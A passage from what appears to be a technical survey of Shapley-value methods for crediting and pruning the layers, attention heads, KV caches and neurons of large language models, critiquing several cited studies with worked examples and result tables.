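Wang, Mittal and colleagues argue that the second-order term spreads credit among similar texts in the training data. It does so only within a batch. With 16 texts per batch and hundreds of thousands in the dataset, two copies of a text will seldom be in the same batch. If they appear in different steps, the later copy usually gets less credit because the model has already learned from the earlier one. Two owners of the same text can then receive different amounts of credit, depending on whose copy the training run happened to use first.

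## Layers as players

A layer game starts from a trained model, so evaluating a coalition requires no further training. For a coalition S of layers, v(S) measures how well the model predicts text or answers questions when it runs only those layers. Most researchers who compute these values want to prune a model, or remove parts of it to make it smaller and faster. Pruning also gives the credits a practical test, because researchers can check whether the pruned model still works.

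### Skipping a layer

A layer adds its update f(h) to the residual stream h. To remove the layer, a researcher skips this addition, so h passes unchanged to the next layer. The remaining layers run in their original sequence. If players join in a random order, that order only determines which layers are present at each step.

Skipping a layer also changes what every later layer receives. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1 and passes through two layers. Layer 1 adds twice the number it receives, and layer 2 adds three times what it receives, so the stream goes from 1 to 3 to 12. Layer 1 adds only 2, but skipping it lowers the result by 8, because layer 2 then adds 3 instead of 9. The two layers have a joint dividend of 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6, and their Shapley values are 5 and 6.

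Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, use this to explain why the damage from removing several layers doesn't equal the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Removing more layers can even improve a damaged model. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *EvoPress*, measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. One pruned version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 188 on Wikipedia text. When they removed further parts and restored none, it fell to 24, so those parts had a negative marginal contribution in the damaged model.

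### The model with no layers

When every layer is absent, the model converts each token's initial list of numbers directly into probabilities for the next token. Nobody trained it to work this way, so its predictions are probably useless, but a researcher can still measure their score in one run.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* that the empty model, with no layers, scores zero. Their value function is 1 divided by the perplexity, so the assumption makes almost no difference. A model that guessed evenly among 32,000 tokens would score 0.00003, while the complete LLaMA-7B scores 0.176. But they also illustrate the method with accuracy, and again set the empty model's score to zero. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25% accuracy, so assuming zero would credit the layers with 25 percentage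 points that guessing alone would achieve.

Such an error doesn't affect the ranking. The value of the empty coalition enters each player's Shapley value once, with a weight of 1/n, so a wrong value shifts all the credits by the same amount. With 32 layers, the 25 points would add about 0.8 to each.

### Removing at most four parts

*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024), an early study of layer credits, covered Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. It treats the two parts of each layer as separate players. The attention part contains the heads, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and therefore 64 players. The value function is accuracy on one of six question-answering tests.

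Zhang and colleagues reason that a model with many parts missing performs no better than chance, so removing another part makes no difference. They therefore remove at most four parts at a time, and only neighbouring ones, since nearby parts should interact most. This leaves about 250 coalitions instead of 2^64.

In Llama 3 8B, the first attention part and the first two feed-forward parts together received 29.1% of the credit, compared with the 4.7% that any three parts would receive if credit were equal. The top three received 37.0% in Llama 3 70B and 37.5% in Mixtral. Zhang and colleagues call these early parts cornerstone layers. Removing one of them from Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy by 29.3% on average, often to the level of guessing, while removing any other part lowered it by 1.6% on average. Mixtral depended less on its cornerstone layers and stayed above guessing in five of the six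 tests.

The claim that early layers are indispensable is well supported, because removing them one at a time shows it directly. The percentages of credit are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe 47.6%, the figure for the top four parts of Llama 3 70B, as a contribution to the model's performance, but it is a share of the sum of the estimates, which need not equal the performance. For example, if removing any one of three parts reduces a model to guessing, the effects of the three removals add up to three times the model's performance above guessing. Shapley's formula would instead divide that performance among the three parts, so their shares would add up to it only once.

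Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the smaller coalitions inflates the values, but they expect the ranking of the layers to stay accurate. It would if losing any four parts left the model only able to guess, but that seems unlikely. Suppose a model collapses when it loses any one of three cornerstone parts. If its 64 parts are removed in random order, the first cornerstone is removed at about the 16th step on average. The model keeps working even longer if the removals are well chosen. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B still averaged 62% on six tests after losing seven whole layers, compared with 76% when complete.

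The method therefore misses many coalitions in which replaceable layers would be useful. In the earlier game with a question and two redundant sentences, the question gets all the credit if the calculation uses only coalitions missing at most one player. Stopping early favours irreplaceable layers in the same way and probably makes the credit look more concentrated than it is.

The shortcut does not satisfy efficiency. It also does not satisfy symmetry, because two interchangeable layers at different depths have different neighbours. A layer that never changes the score still gets zero credit, and credits for separate tests can still be added.

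### A window of neighbours

Sun and colleagues calculate that computing exact values for 32 layers takes 32 × 2^32 evaluations, about 137 billion. Reusing stored scores would reduce this to 2^32, about 4.3 billion, which is still far too many.

Sun and colleagues' approximation resembles the sliding window that Naudot and colleagues used for prompts, but each layer has only one window. The window contains three, five or seven consecutive layers, with the layer itself in the middle except near the ends of the model. The layer's credit is its Shapley value in the game among the layers in its window, while all other layers stay present. Windows of five layers require 512 coalitions for the whole model.

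The Shapley values of all five layers in one window add up to what the model loses without those five. But the method keeps only one value from each window, so the 32 results have no common total and efficiency fails. Symmetry fails too. If two layers are adjacent and can fully replace each other, each gets half of what they are worth together. If they are ten layers apart, no window contains both, so each layer's substitute is always present and each gets zero.

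Sun and colleagues defend the windows by arguing that a model with only a few, widely separated layers is no use for judging any of them. That is a good reason not to average over such models, but leaving them out produces a different quantity from the Shapley value, one that measures how much a nearly complete model loses when a layer is removed.

They use the credits to set pruning rates. Every layer stays in the model but loses some of its individual parameters, and layers with more credit lose fewer. For an overall rate ρ, the rate for layer *t* is

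$$\rho_t=\rho-a_t+\bar a,\qquad a_t=2\lambda\,\frac{\hat\phi_t-\hat\phi_{min}}{\hat\phi_{max}-\hat\phi_{min}}$$

where φ̂_t is the credit of layer *t*, ā is the average of all the a_t, and λ is 0.1 in the experiments. The most and least valuable layers always differ by 20 percentage points. Sun and colleagues intend all rates to stay within λ of ρ, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose ρ is 50%, one cornerstone layer has a high credit, and the other 31 layers have equally low ones. The cornerstone layer then loses 30.6% of its parameters, well below the intended minimum of 40%, and every other layer loses 50.6%.

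The table shows LLaMA-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text after pruning every layer at the same rate and after pruning each layer at its credit-based rate. Before pruning, the perplexity is 5.68. Three existing methods determine which parameters to remove within a layer. Magnitude removes the smallest parameters, Wanda also uses the size of the inputs those parameters multiply, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining parameters to compensate.

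| Method | 50% removed, same rate | 50% removed, by credit | 70% removed, same rate | 70% removed, by credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 15.98 | 48,426 | 30,587 |
| Wanda | 7.09 | 7.06 | 70.84 | 34.95 |
| SparseGPT | 6.87 | 6.83 | 18.42 | 15.10 |

At 70% sparsity, the credit-based rates halve the perplexity for Wanda and lower it by 18% for SparseGPT. At 50%, the gains are tiny, and the figures in the table come from the best of the three window sizes. With windows of three or seven layers, Wanda's perplexity was slightly worse than with the same rate for every layer. OWL is a fairer comparison because it also varies the rates, basing them on unusually large signals inside each layer. On LLaMA-7B at 50%, the credit-based rates gave lower perplexity than OWL, by 0.03 for Wanda and 0.04 for SparseGPT. The comparisons with OWL stop at 50%, so it's unclear how much of the large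 gain at 70% requires Shapley values.

### A network that predicts the score

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, use whole layers as players and remove many more at once. Their value function is the complete model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's, so it is 1 for the complete model and 0.5 if pruning doubles the perplexity. For a model with 32 layers, such as LLaMA-2-7B, the method has three steps:

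1. Draw 8,000 random coalitions, in equal numbers with 30, 27, 24, 21 and 18 layers, and measure each one's score on ten short passages from books.
2. Train a small network to predict the score from a list of 32 ones and zeros that shows which layers are present.
3. Draw 80,000 coalitions of the same sizes. For each layer, average the difference between the predicted scores with and without it.

This takes about half an hour on one V100 processor. Ding and colleagues estimate that running the language model for every coalition in the last step would take 160 to 320 hours.

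The method samples a fixed number of coalitions of each size (stratified sampling), much as Shapley's formula gives every size the same total weight. But the formula covers sizes 0 to 31, and the method uses no coalition with fewer than 17 layers, so more than half of the weight is missing and the values may not add up to the total. Prediction errors also weaken the other guarantees, because the network can give different credits to interchangeable layers, or some credit to a layer that has no effect.

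The network predicts scores poorly for coalition sizes it wasn't trained on. Its predictions explained about 94% of the variation in scores for new coalitions of the sizes it had trained on, but 25% when Ding and colleagues replaced three of the five sizes with 16, 14 and 12 layers.

How much the missing coalitions matter depends on the scale. Suppose the complete model has a perplexity of 6, and adding a layer to a broken model lowers its perplexity from 60,000 to 600. The score used by Ding and colleagues rises by only 0.01, whereas it rises by 0.5 if a layer lowers the perplexity from 12 to 6. Measured by the loss, the improvements are 4.6 and 0.7, so repairing the broken model counts for more. Models that have collapsed therefore contribute almost nothing on the ratio scale, and leaving them out should change the ranking little, but they could dominate the result if the loss is the value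 function.

### From credit to pruning

Pruning the layers with the lowest Shapley values can remove the wrong layers, even when the values are exact. Suppose a model has three layers and two must be removed. Layer 1 contributes 4. Layers 2 and 3 are interchangeable and contribute 6, whether one or both are present, so the complete model has a value of 10. The Shapley values are 4 for layer 1 and 3 each for layers 2 and 3. Removing the two layers with the lowest values leaves layer 1 and a value of 4, whereas keeping either layer 2 or layer 3 would leave a value of 6.

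| Ranking | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layers removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| Left-out effect | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| Alone effect | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 and one copy | 4 |

The Shapley value splits the 6 between the two copies, so each ranks below layer 1, even though the model needs one of them more than it needs layer 1. The alone effect gives the right answer here only because a single layer remains. If the engineer is removing just one layer, they should use the Shapley value or the left-out effect, since both identify a copy, which can be removed without loss.

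The data game has the same weakness. Wang, Yang and colleagues proved that Shapley values alone can't guarantee a good choice between two subsets. For layers, a simple fix is to recalculate after each removal. Once layer 2 is gone, the left-out effects are 4 for layer 1 and 6 for layer 3, so the engineer removes layer 1 and loses only 4.

Retesting layers after each removal doesn't always find the best combination to remove, as happened in a real model tested by Ding and colleagues. Removing layer 27 alone gave the lowest perplexity, 14.985, followed by layer 10 at 14.992 and layer 11 at 15.015. Removing layers 27 and 10 together raised perplexity to 15.454, and an engineer who retested after the first removal would have chosen the same pair. Removing layers 10 and 11 raised it less, to 15.428. The difference is very small, so this case shows that the problem occurs in practice but not that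 it does much harm to performance.

An engineer who only needs a good combination of layers to remove can search for one directly, without calculating each layer's credit. Sieberling and colleagues tried all 8,008 ways to remove six pairs of neighbouring layers from Llama 3 8B. Their search algorithm, which repeatedly swaps removed layers for others and keeps the best version, found the best of these combinations after testing 56. This kind of search doesn't show what each layer contributed.

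### Shapley rankings against simpler ones

Ding and colleagues compared their ranking with three simpler methods, and all four used the same passages to choose layers. SLEB removes the layer that seems most redundant, then retests the others before removing another. Shortened-LLaMA scores each layer once, by how sensitive the model's perplexity is to that layer. ShortGPT compares the numbers that enter a layer with those that leave it and removes the layers that change them least. The table gives LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

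| Layers removed | SLEB | Shortened-LLaMA | ShortGPT | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 27.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 58.1 | 304.5 | 158.0 | 38.1 |

The Shapley-based ranking is far better than the two methods that score each layer only once, but SLEB comes close until twelve layers are removed. The advantage over SLEB at twelve layers is the least certain. When Ding and colleagues varied the number of sampled coalitions from 3,000 to 15,000, the perplexity after twelve removals ranged from 38.1 to 54.6, and the main result is the lowest of the five. With 100 passages instead of ten, the perplexity was 61.9, worse than SLEB's. The advantage at nine layers is smaller but appeared in all of these variations.

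The methods differed little in accuracy. The complete model averaged 61.9% over nine tests. With six layers removed, the average was 52.3% using the Shapley-based ranking and 51.4% using SLEB. With three removed, Shortened-LLaMA was slightly ahead of the Shapley-based ranking, at 58.2% against 57.8%. When twelve layers were removed from Llama 3 8B, the Shapley-based ranking did worse than SLEB on Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 305 against 127, but better on two other collections of text.

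Closer approximations of the full Shapley value did not improve pruning. When Ding and colleagues drew coalitions at random, so that most contained about half of the layers, the perplexity after nine removals was 60.0 instead of 24.6. Sun and colleagues compared their windows with a standard estimate of the Shapley value, and the windows gave slightly better results for Wanda and SparseGPT. Sampling error may explain part of this difference, since the standard estimate had a budget of only 5,000 evaluations. But both results make sense if pruning depends on how a nearly complete model behaves, because the Shapley value also counts what a layer contributes to a model of five layers, which is irrelevant to an engineer who plans to keep 23.

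The choice of value function can matter more than the ranking method. Kim and colleagues compared ranking layers by the effect of leaving each one out with six more elaborate searches, none of which used Shapley values. When they removed seven layers from Llama 3 8B, the simple ranking took nine minutes and left the model with 58.0% accuracy, while the best search took 71 minutes and left it with 60.9%. They call such gains marginal, although the gap was more than 7 points when they removed nine layers from Qwen3 8B.

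Kim and colleagues also ran every method with two scores, perplexity on web text and a measure of how clearly the model prefers correct answers to common-sense questions. The methods selected different layers depending on the score. When the simple ranking removed nine layers from Qwen3 8B, the average perplexity was 32 with the perplexity score and about 54,000 with the common-sense score, but the two pruned models had almost the same accuracy on six question-answering tests, 54.7% and 53.3%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the texts because both changed together, but a layer can clearly appear useless in one game and be essential in another.

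Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SliMOO*, found the same problem across skills. When ShortGPT removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 78.5 to 77.8, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 80.8 to 12.7. The effect of leaving out a single part also depended on the task. One feed-forward part mattered for every task, while another, much later in the model, mattered mainly for writing code. Engineers should therefore check a part's value for each task before removing it.

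### Fewer bits instead of no layer

Skipping a layer is a harsh way to represent its absence. Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues (2025) found in *IMPQ* that the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B soared after about five layers were skipped. Marginal contributions measured beyond that point are differences between broken models, and they vary widely with the order in which layers are skipped.

Zhao and colleagues use a milder rule. An absent layer still runs, but with each parameter stored in 2 bits instead of 4, which makes it less precise. The value function is the loss. For each of 100 random orders, they start with every layer at 4 bits and lower the layers to 2 bits one at a time. Because each order includes every layer, the credits add up exactly to the difference in loss between the model with all layers at 4 bits and the model with all layers at 2. The calculation takes about 18 hours for Llama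 3.1 8B on one A40 GPU.

The credits then help decide which layers should keep 4 bits when memory is limited. With the GPTQ method of reducing precision, at an average of 3 to 3.5 bits, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 28.8 when the credits guided this choice and 45.0 when the best of four simpler scores did. Most of the gain seems to come from the layers' individual credits. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of it to their estimates of how pairs of layers interact, but in their own test on Llama 3.2 3B, including the interactions lowered the average perplexity by less than 1%, from 2,810 to 2,790.

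These credits measure the value of a layer's extra precision, not the value of the layer itself. A layer that works almost as well with 2 bits would get very little credit in this game, even if the model depended on it completely.

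## Attention heads as players

The players in a head game are the attention heads, which divide the model more finely than layers do. The feed-forward parts of the layers run in every coalition. Researchers have used head games to find heads that harm a model and to decide how much memory each head needs.

### A gate on every head

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, give every head a gate G_h, which is 1 if the head is present and 0 if it is absent. The attention part of a layer then adds up only the heads whose gates are open:

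$$\text{output}=\sum_h G_h\,A_h(x)$$

Here A_h(x) is what head h contributes for the input x. The value of a coalition S is the model's accuracy with only the heads in S switched on, minus its accuracy with all heads off:

$$v(S)=M(S)-M(\varnothing)$$

When every gate is closed, the feed-forward parts still process each position, but no information moves between positions. Such a model may label many words correctly as nouns or verbs, because a word's form often shows which it is. But when the model that Held and Yang used judges whether one sentence follows from another, it reads its answer from a special token at the start of the text. Without heads, that position receives nothing from either sentence, so the answer is always the same. There is therefore much less credit to divide among the heads in word labelling than in sentence comparison, even if the full model is equally accurate in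 both.

Keeping the feed-forward parts on also affects the heads' credits. If an effect requires both a head and a feed-forward part, the head gets the whole dividend, because the feed-forward part is not a player.

### Zero, an average or an output from another prompt

A closed gate sets the head's output to zero. A researcher can instead replace the output with the head's average over many inputs, or with its output on a different input. This choice can greatly change the head's credit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a head's output x is 5 on questions whose answer is "yes" and 3 on questions whose answer is "no", and the rest of the model converts x into log-odds of 2(x − 4) for "yes". If this head is the only player, its credit on a "yes" question under each replacement is as follows.

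| What the head outputs | x | Log-odds of "yes" | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal output | 5 | 2 | |
| Zero | 0 | −8 | 10 |
| Its average | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Its output on a "no" question | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Its output on another "yes" question | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Setting the output to zero removes both the signal and the constant 4, which carries no information about the answer. On a "no" question, the same rule gives the head a credit of −6, because zeroing the output moves the model further toward "no" than the head's real output does.

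Replacing the head's output with its average removes only what varies between questions. But the average here is 4, which this head never outputs. In a realistic model, where a head outputs many numbers, the average can be far from anything the later layers received in training. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir, 2026) replaces the activity of neurons with averages and gives the same warning about its own results.

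If a head's output is replaced with its output on another prompt, the replacement is always a value the head really produces. However, it carries information about the other prompt's question, so it can steer the model toward a wrong answer instead of only removing support for the right one. The head's credit then reflects its contribution to the difference between the model's answers to the two questions, and is zero if its output is the same for both. Corresponding words must also be at the same positions in both prompts, or the replacement will be inserted at the wrong word.

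Zero is the right choice for an engineer who plans to delete heads, because deleting a head sets its output to zero. The other two are usually better for learning what information a head carries.

### Heads that lower accuracy

Held and Yang studied XLM-R, a model trained on text in many languages. Such models tend to get worse at each language as developers add more languages. Held and Yang suspected that some heads specialise in patterns in one language and add noise in others. They trained the model further on English examples only and computed a separate set of credits for each language, using 512 examples per language.

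The model has 144 heads, far too many for an exact calculation. Held and Yang started from the complete model, closed the heads' gates in random order and stopped once fewer than half of the heads remained. The credits therefore describe what each head contributes to a mostly complete model and need not sum to the total.

A second shortcut saves work on heads that are clearly useful. After t samples of a head's marginal contribution, with an average of μ̂ and a standard deviation of σ, the true average μ probably satisfies

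$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t}$$

where R is the range of possible contributions, which they set to 1, and δ is the accepted risk of error, 0.1. Sampling stops for a head as soon as this interval lies above zero. Held and Yang remove a head only if the whole interval lies below zero. This is a strict test. The last term is about 10.2/t, so even a head that costs exactly one point of accuracy in every coalition needs more than 1,000 samples. The calculation took several days on one GPU and about a hundred times as much computation as a method based on gradients.

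The table shows test accuracy for five of the languages before and after removing harmful heads. In the inference task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the tagging task, it labels each word's part of speech.

| Language | Inference: heads removed | Before | After | Tagging: heads removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
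| English | 4 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| French | 5 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 2 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Urdu | 6 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 4 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Swahili | 5 | 63.4 | 63.8 | no data | | |
| Chinese | 9 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 18 | 50.2 | 62.6 |

Across all 15 languages, inference accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points without further training. In tagging, accuracy improved in 6 of 13 languages, and the method identified no heads to remove in the other 7. Removing the same number of heads at random usually lowered inference accuracy. The large gain in Chinese tagging is weaker evidence for the method, because removing 18 random heads also raised accuracy, to 55.3.

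The results show that some heads do harm, but they give less support to the idea that each language has its own harmful heads. One head in the sixth layer was among the two most harmful for 14 of the 15 languages, including English, and helpful only for Swahili. When Held and Yang chose the heads for every language from the English credits, inference accuracy was the same as before in eight languages, better in two and worse in five. So most of the benefit seems to come from heads that do harm in nearly every language. The English credits were no help in tagging, where no head had a negative credit for English.

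In one Swahili example that Held and Yang examined, the unusual head connected the endings of two verb forms that both mean "I live". But in 56% of Swahili inputs, compared with 41% in other languages, every token attended mainly to the markers that separate sentences. Some researchers take attention to these markers as a sign that a head has found nothing relevant. Held and Yang suggest that the head detects a rare Swahili pattern and mostly adds noise elsewhere.

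When they ranked all the heads by credits from nearly complete models and removed more than half, leaving 44% of the model's capacity, accuracy was 15.1 points higher than with a ranking from ordinary random orders. As with layers, these credits were the better guide to pruning, although the difference may be partly due to more noise in the ordinary estimate.

### Sharing out memory

A head uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The key determines how much attention the token gets, and the value is the information the head retrieves from it. While writing an answer, a model keeps these lists in a cache to avoid recomputing them. For long texts, the cache takes up a lot of memory. *CoKV* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a cooperative game to decide how many tokens each head's cache should keep.

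In Llama 3 8B, four heads share each cache, so the players are 256 caches. The value function is accuracy on one task. An absent cache keeps its entries for the latest eight tokens and loses the rest only after the model has processed the prompt. All heads stay on. A head that always attends to the previous token would lose nothing it needs and get no credit, even if the model failed completely without it. CoKV therefore measures the value of keeping older entries, much as the game with 2-bit and 4-bit layers measured the value of extra precision.

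The method estimates credits with a different form of Shapley's formula:

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|-1}}$$

Each term compares the value of a coalition with the value of everyone outside it. This gives the same result as averaging a player's marginal contribution over all orders of the players. The marginal contribution is the value just after the player joins minus the value of the players who came before. Reversing an order swaps the players before with the players after, so the two groups have the same average value over all orders, and either can be subtracted. Subtracting the value of the players after lets a single pair of measurements, v(S) and v(N \ S), provide a sample for every member of S at once.

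Sun, Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation further by using only coalitions of 32, 64, 96 and 128 caches, because they found that different sizes gave similar distributions of credit. They call the result the Sliced Shapley value. Its sign doesn't show whether a cache helps or harms. S is never larger than the rest of the caches, so v(S) − v(N \ S) is usually negative, and the average credit is below zero even if every cache helps. In the earlier game with a question and two redundant sentences, using only coalitions of one player would give the question 0 and each sentence −1. This ranks the players correctly but wrongly suggests that the sentences are harmful.

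CoKV uses only the relative sizes of the credits, so this does not affect the allocation. The caches with the lowest credits keep only the eight-token window. The others share the remaining memory in proportion to how far their credits exceed the cut-off. Sun, Zhang and colleagues chose how many caches would keep only the window separately for each task.

They tested the method on 16 tasks with long texts, such as answering questions about several documents. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average score at two memory sizes. SnapKV gives every cache the same amount of memory, and HeadKV-R2 scores each head in isolation by how well it retrieves and reasons.

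| Average entries per cache | SnapKV | HeadKV-R2 | CoKV | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 34.9 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 41.7 |
| 1,024 | 40.8 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 41.7 |

CoKV was the best of these methods at both sizes, and at 1,024 entries it outperformed the full cache. Sun, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to finding caches that hurt the model. But HeadKV-R2 also beat the full cache, so discarding entries can help without a cooperative game. CoKV also has an advantage in this comparison because it computes new credits for each task from 15% of that task's data, whereas HeadKV-R2 uses the same scores for every task. Some of CoKV's lead could come from this tuning rather than from measuring cooperation.

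A more direct test reduced half of the caches to their minimal windows. On a set of trivia questions, the score fell from 91.0 to 76.3 when that half was the one ranked lowest by CoKV, to 41.0 when it was the one ranked lowest by HeadKV-R2, and to 31.3 when it was chosen at random. CoKV's ranking clearly contains information about which caches matter for the task.

### A score for varied attention patterns

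The value function in Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, involves no task at all. Bouchaffra ran three models on 500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. For each head and problem, a list recorded which position received the most attention from each token. The value of a coalition of heads is the joint entropy of their lists:

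$$v(S)=H(S)=-\sum_{\ell}p_S(\ell)\,\ln p_S(\ell)$$

where p_S(ℓ) is the share of problems on which the heads in S produce the combination of lists ℓ. The entropy is 0 if the combination is the same for every problem, and it reaches its maximum of ln 500, about 6.215, if every problem produces a different one.

The dividend of two heads is H(i, j) − H(i) − H(j). This is minus their mutual information I(i; j), which measures how much one head's list reveals about the other's. Bouchaffra ignores the dividends of larger sets when scoring heads. Since the Shapley value splits each pair's dividend in half, the score of a head should be

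$$\phi_i\approx H(i)-\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}I(i;j)$$

A head would then score highly if its patterns varied a lot and differed from those of the other heads. However, Bouchaffra's paper defines the dividend of a pair with the opposite sign and therefore adds half of the mutual information. Using negative entropy as the value would not justify the plus sign, because it would also change the sign of H(i). With the plus sign, a head scores higher the more it duplicates the other heads in its layer.

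Bouchaffra applied this score to TinyLlama, which has 22 layers with 32 heads each, and calculated mutual information only between heads in the same layer. The highest scores were in layers 8 to 16, while many heads in early and late layers had low scores. Bouchaffra connects this pattern with complex reasoning in the middle layers.

The results for the other models suggest a simpler explanation. In the first layer of BERT, nearly every pair of heads had a mutual information of 6.215, the maximum for 500 problems. Two heads reach this maximum whenever each problem produces a unique list in each head, which can easily happen because the problems differ in length and wording. Each list then identifies the problem, so the two heads appear to share all their information, whatever they compute.

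Suppose 31 heads in a TinyLlama layer are at this maximum and one has a lower entropy h. That head shares all of h with each of the others, so its score is h + 31h/2 = 16.5h with the plus sign and h − 31h/2 = −14.5h with the minus sign. The correction would therefore reverse the ranking. If TinyLlama's heads are near the maximum, as BERT's are, a high score shows little more than that a head's attention pattern varies from problem to problem.

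The same ceiling can produce the paper's other main result, that every set of three heads has a negative dividend. Bouchaffra interprets this as redundancy. If two heads have maximum entropy and the third has entropy h, the paper's sign convention gives the set a dividend of −h. One such set in GPT-2, which included a head with unusually low entropy, had a dividend of −5.403.

These scores, whatever their sign, do not measure how much a head contributes to correct answers. Bouchaffra calculated them without switching off any head, and the value function would be the same if the model got all 500 problems wrong. A head that always attends to the previous token gets a low score even if the model depends on it, because the lists it produces differ only in length.

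The score was still somewhat useful for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity on the mathematics problems from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. When less than about 12% of the heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. The paper does not compare the score with any other pruning method.

### Games about attention whose players are not heads

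The players in attention flow are tokens rather than attention heads. The method treats attention as a network of pipes that lead from the tokens through the layers, with attention weights as the pipes' capacities. It usually averages these weights over the heads in each layer, so the calculation doesn't distinguish between individual heads. It then finds the largest total flow that the network can carry. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the flow through each token of a layer is its Shapley value if v(S) is the total flow through the tokens in S. Because they compute the flow only once, for the whole network, removing a token from S subtracts its own flow and leaves the others unchanged, so its marginal contribution is always the same. They also point out that the total flow reflects the model's confidence, not whether its prediction is correct.

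*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) identifies a flaw in this argument. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third position, which can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone can use the whole capacity, and together they can send no more, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. But a single run of the algorithm may send all 0.5 through one token and nothing through the other, which violates symmetry.

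Metzger and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the largest flow for each token separately and defining the value of a coalition as the sum of its tokens' flows. The flows are then Shapley values by definition, which Metzger and colleagues call "trivial". In the example, each token now gets 0.5, for a total of 1, which is twice what the network can carry. The Shapley value adds no information here because the definition of v excludes any interaction between tokens.

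In another construction, the players are measurements of heads. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, try to predict whether a model's answer is right from how widely each head spreads its attention. If a head gives the earlier tokens attention weights p₁, p₂ and so on, its spread is

$$1-\sum_j p_j^2$$

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a spread of 0.18, and two weights of 0.5 give a spread of 0.5. Ostmeier and colleagues expected correct answers to come with more concentrated attention, because training should have settled the attention patterns that familiar knowledge depends on. The average spread over all heads did separate right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.736, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

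They also trained a simple classifier on the separate measurements for each head, 1,024 of them for Llama 3.1 8B. It did better than the plain average on the dataset it was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.867, but no better on other datasets. To see which heads the classifier used, they calculated SHAP values, which are Shapley values for the inputs of a model. The heads with the most credit were mostly in the middle layers.

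These values divide up the classifier's prediction. An absent player is a measurement missing from the classifier's input, and the language model has already finished its answer with every head running. A head can therefore get a lot of credit just because its attention spreads widely when something elsewhere in the model goes wrong. The training method also favours classifiers that ignore many measurements. If two heads always have nearly the same spread, the classifier may use one and ignore the other, even though switching off either head might have the same effect on the answer.

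### Heads and neurons together

The feed-forward part of a layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Llama 3 8B has 458,752 neurons, so a single random order would require that many evaluations of the model. Shreyas and colleagues looked for individual neurons that had unusually large effects when left out of medical versions of several models, rather than trying to calculate Shapley values.

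To treat a neuron as absent, Shreyas and colleagues keep the sign of every number in its list but replace each magnitude with the average, so (3, −1, 2) becomes (2, −2, 2). This is milder than deletion because the neuron still contributes with the same overall strength and loses only the differences in magnitude between its numbers. After using gradients to narrow down the candidates, they measured how much this change reduced the model's preference for the correct answer over the strongest wrong one on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

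In AlphaMed-8B, they found 64 important neurons. Replacing the activity of all 64 with their averages lowered accuracy on MedQA from 71.3% to 42.9%. On two other medical tests, accuracy was unchanged or slightly higher. As with layers, importance varied with the test. However, the experiment did not compare these neurons with random sets of 64.

In an appendix, Shreyas and colleagues also removed attention heads, first alone and then together with the important neurons. In AlphaMed-8B, removing the heads caused a loss of 5.557, removing the neurons caused a loss of 2.071, and removing both caused a loss of 5.822. The combined loss is 1.806 smaller than the sum of the two separate losses, a gap they describe as redundancy.

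These numbers indicate the opposite when the heads are treated as one player in a game and the neurons as another, with the rest of the model fixed. If the value with both absent is set to zero, the full coalition is worth 5.822. The heads alone are worth 5.822 − 2.071 = 3.751, and the neurons alone are worth 5.822 − 5.557 = 0.265. Together they are worth 1.806 more than the sum of these two values.

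| Measure | Heads | Neurons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone effect | 3.751 | 0.265 | 4.016 |
| Left-out effect | 5.557 | 2.071 | 7.628 |
| Shapley value | 4.654 | 1.168 | 5.822 |

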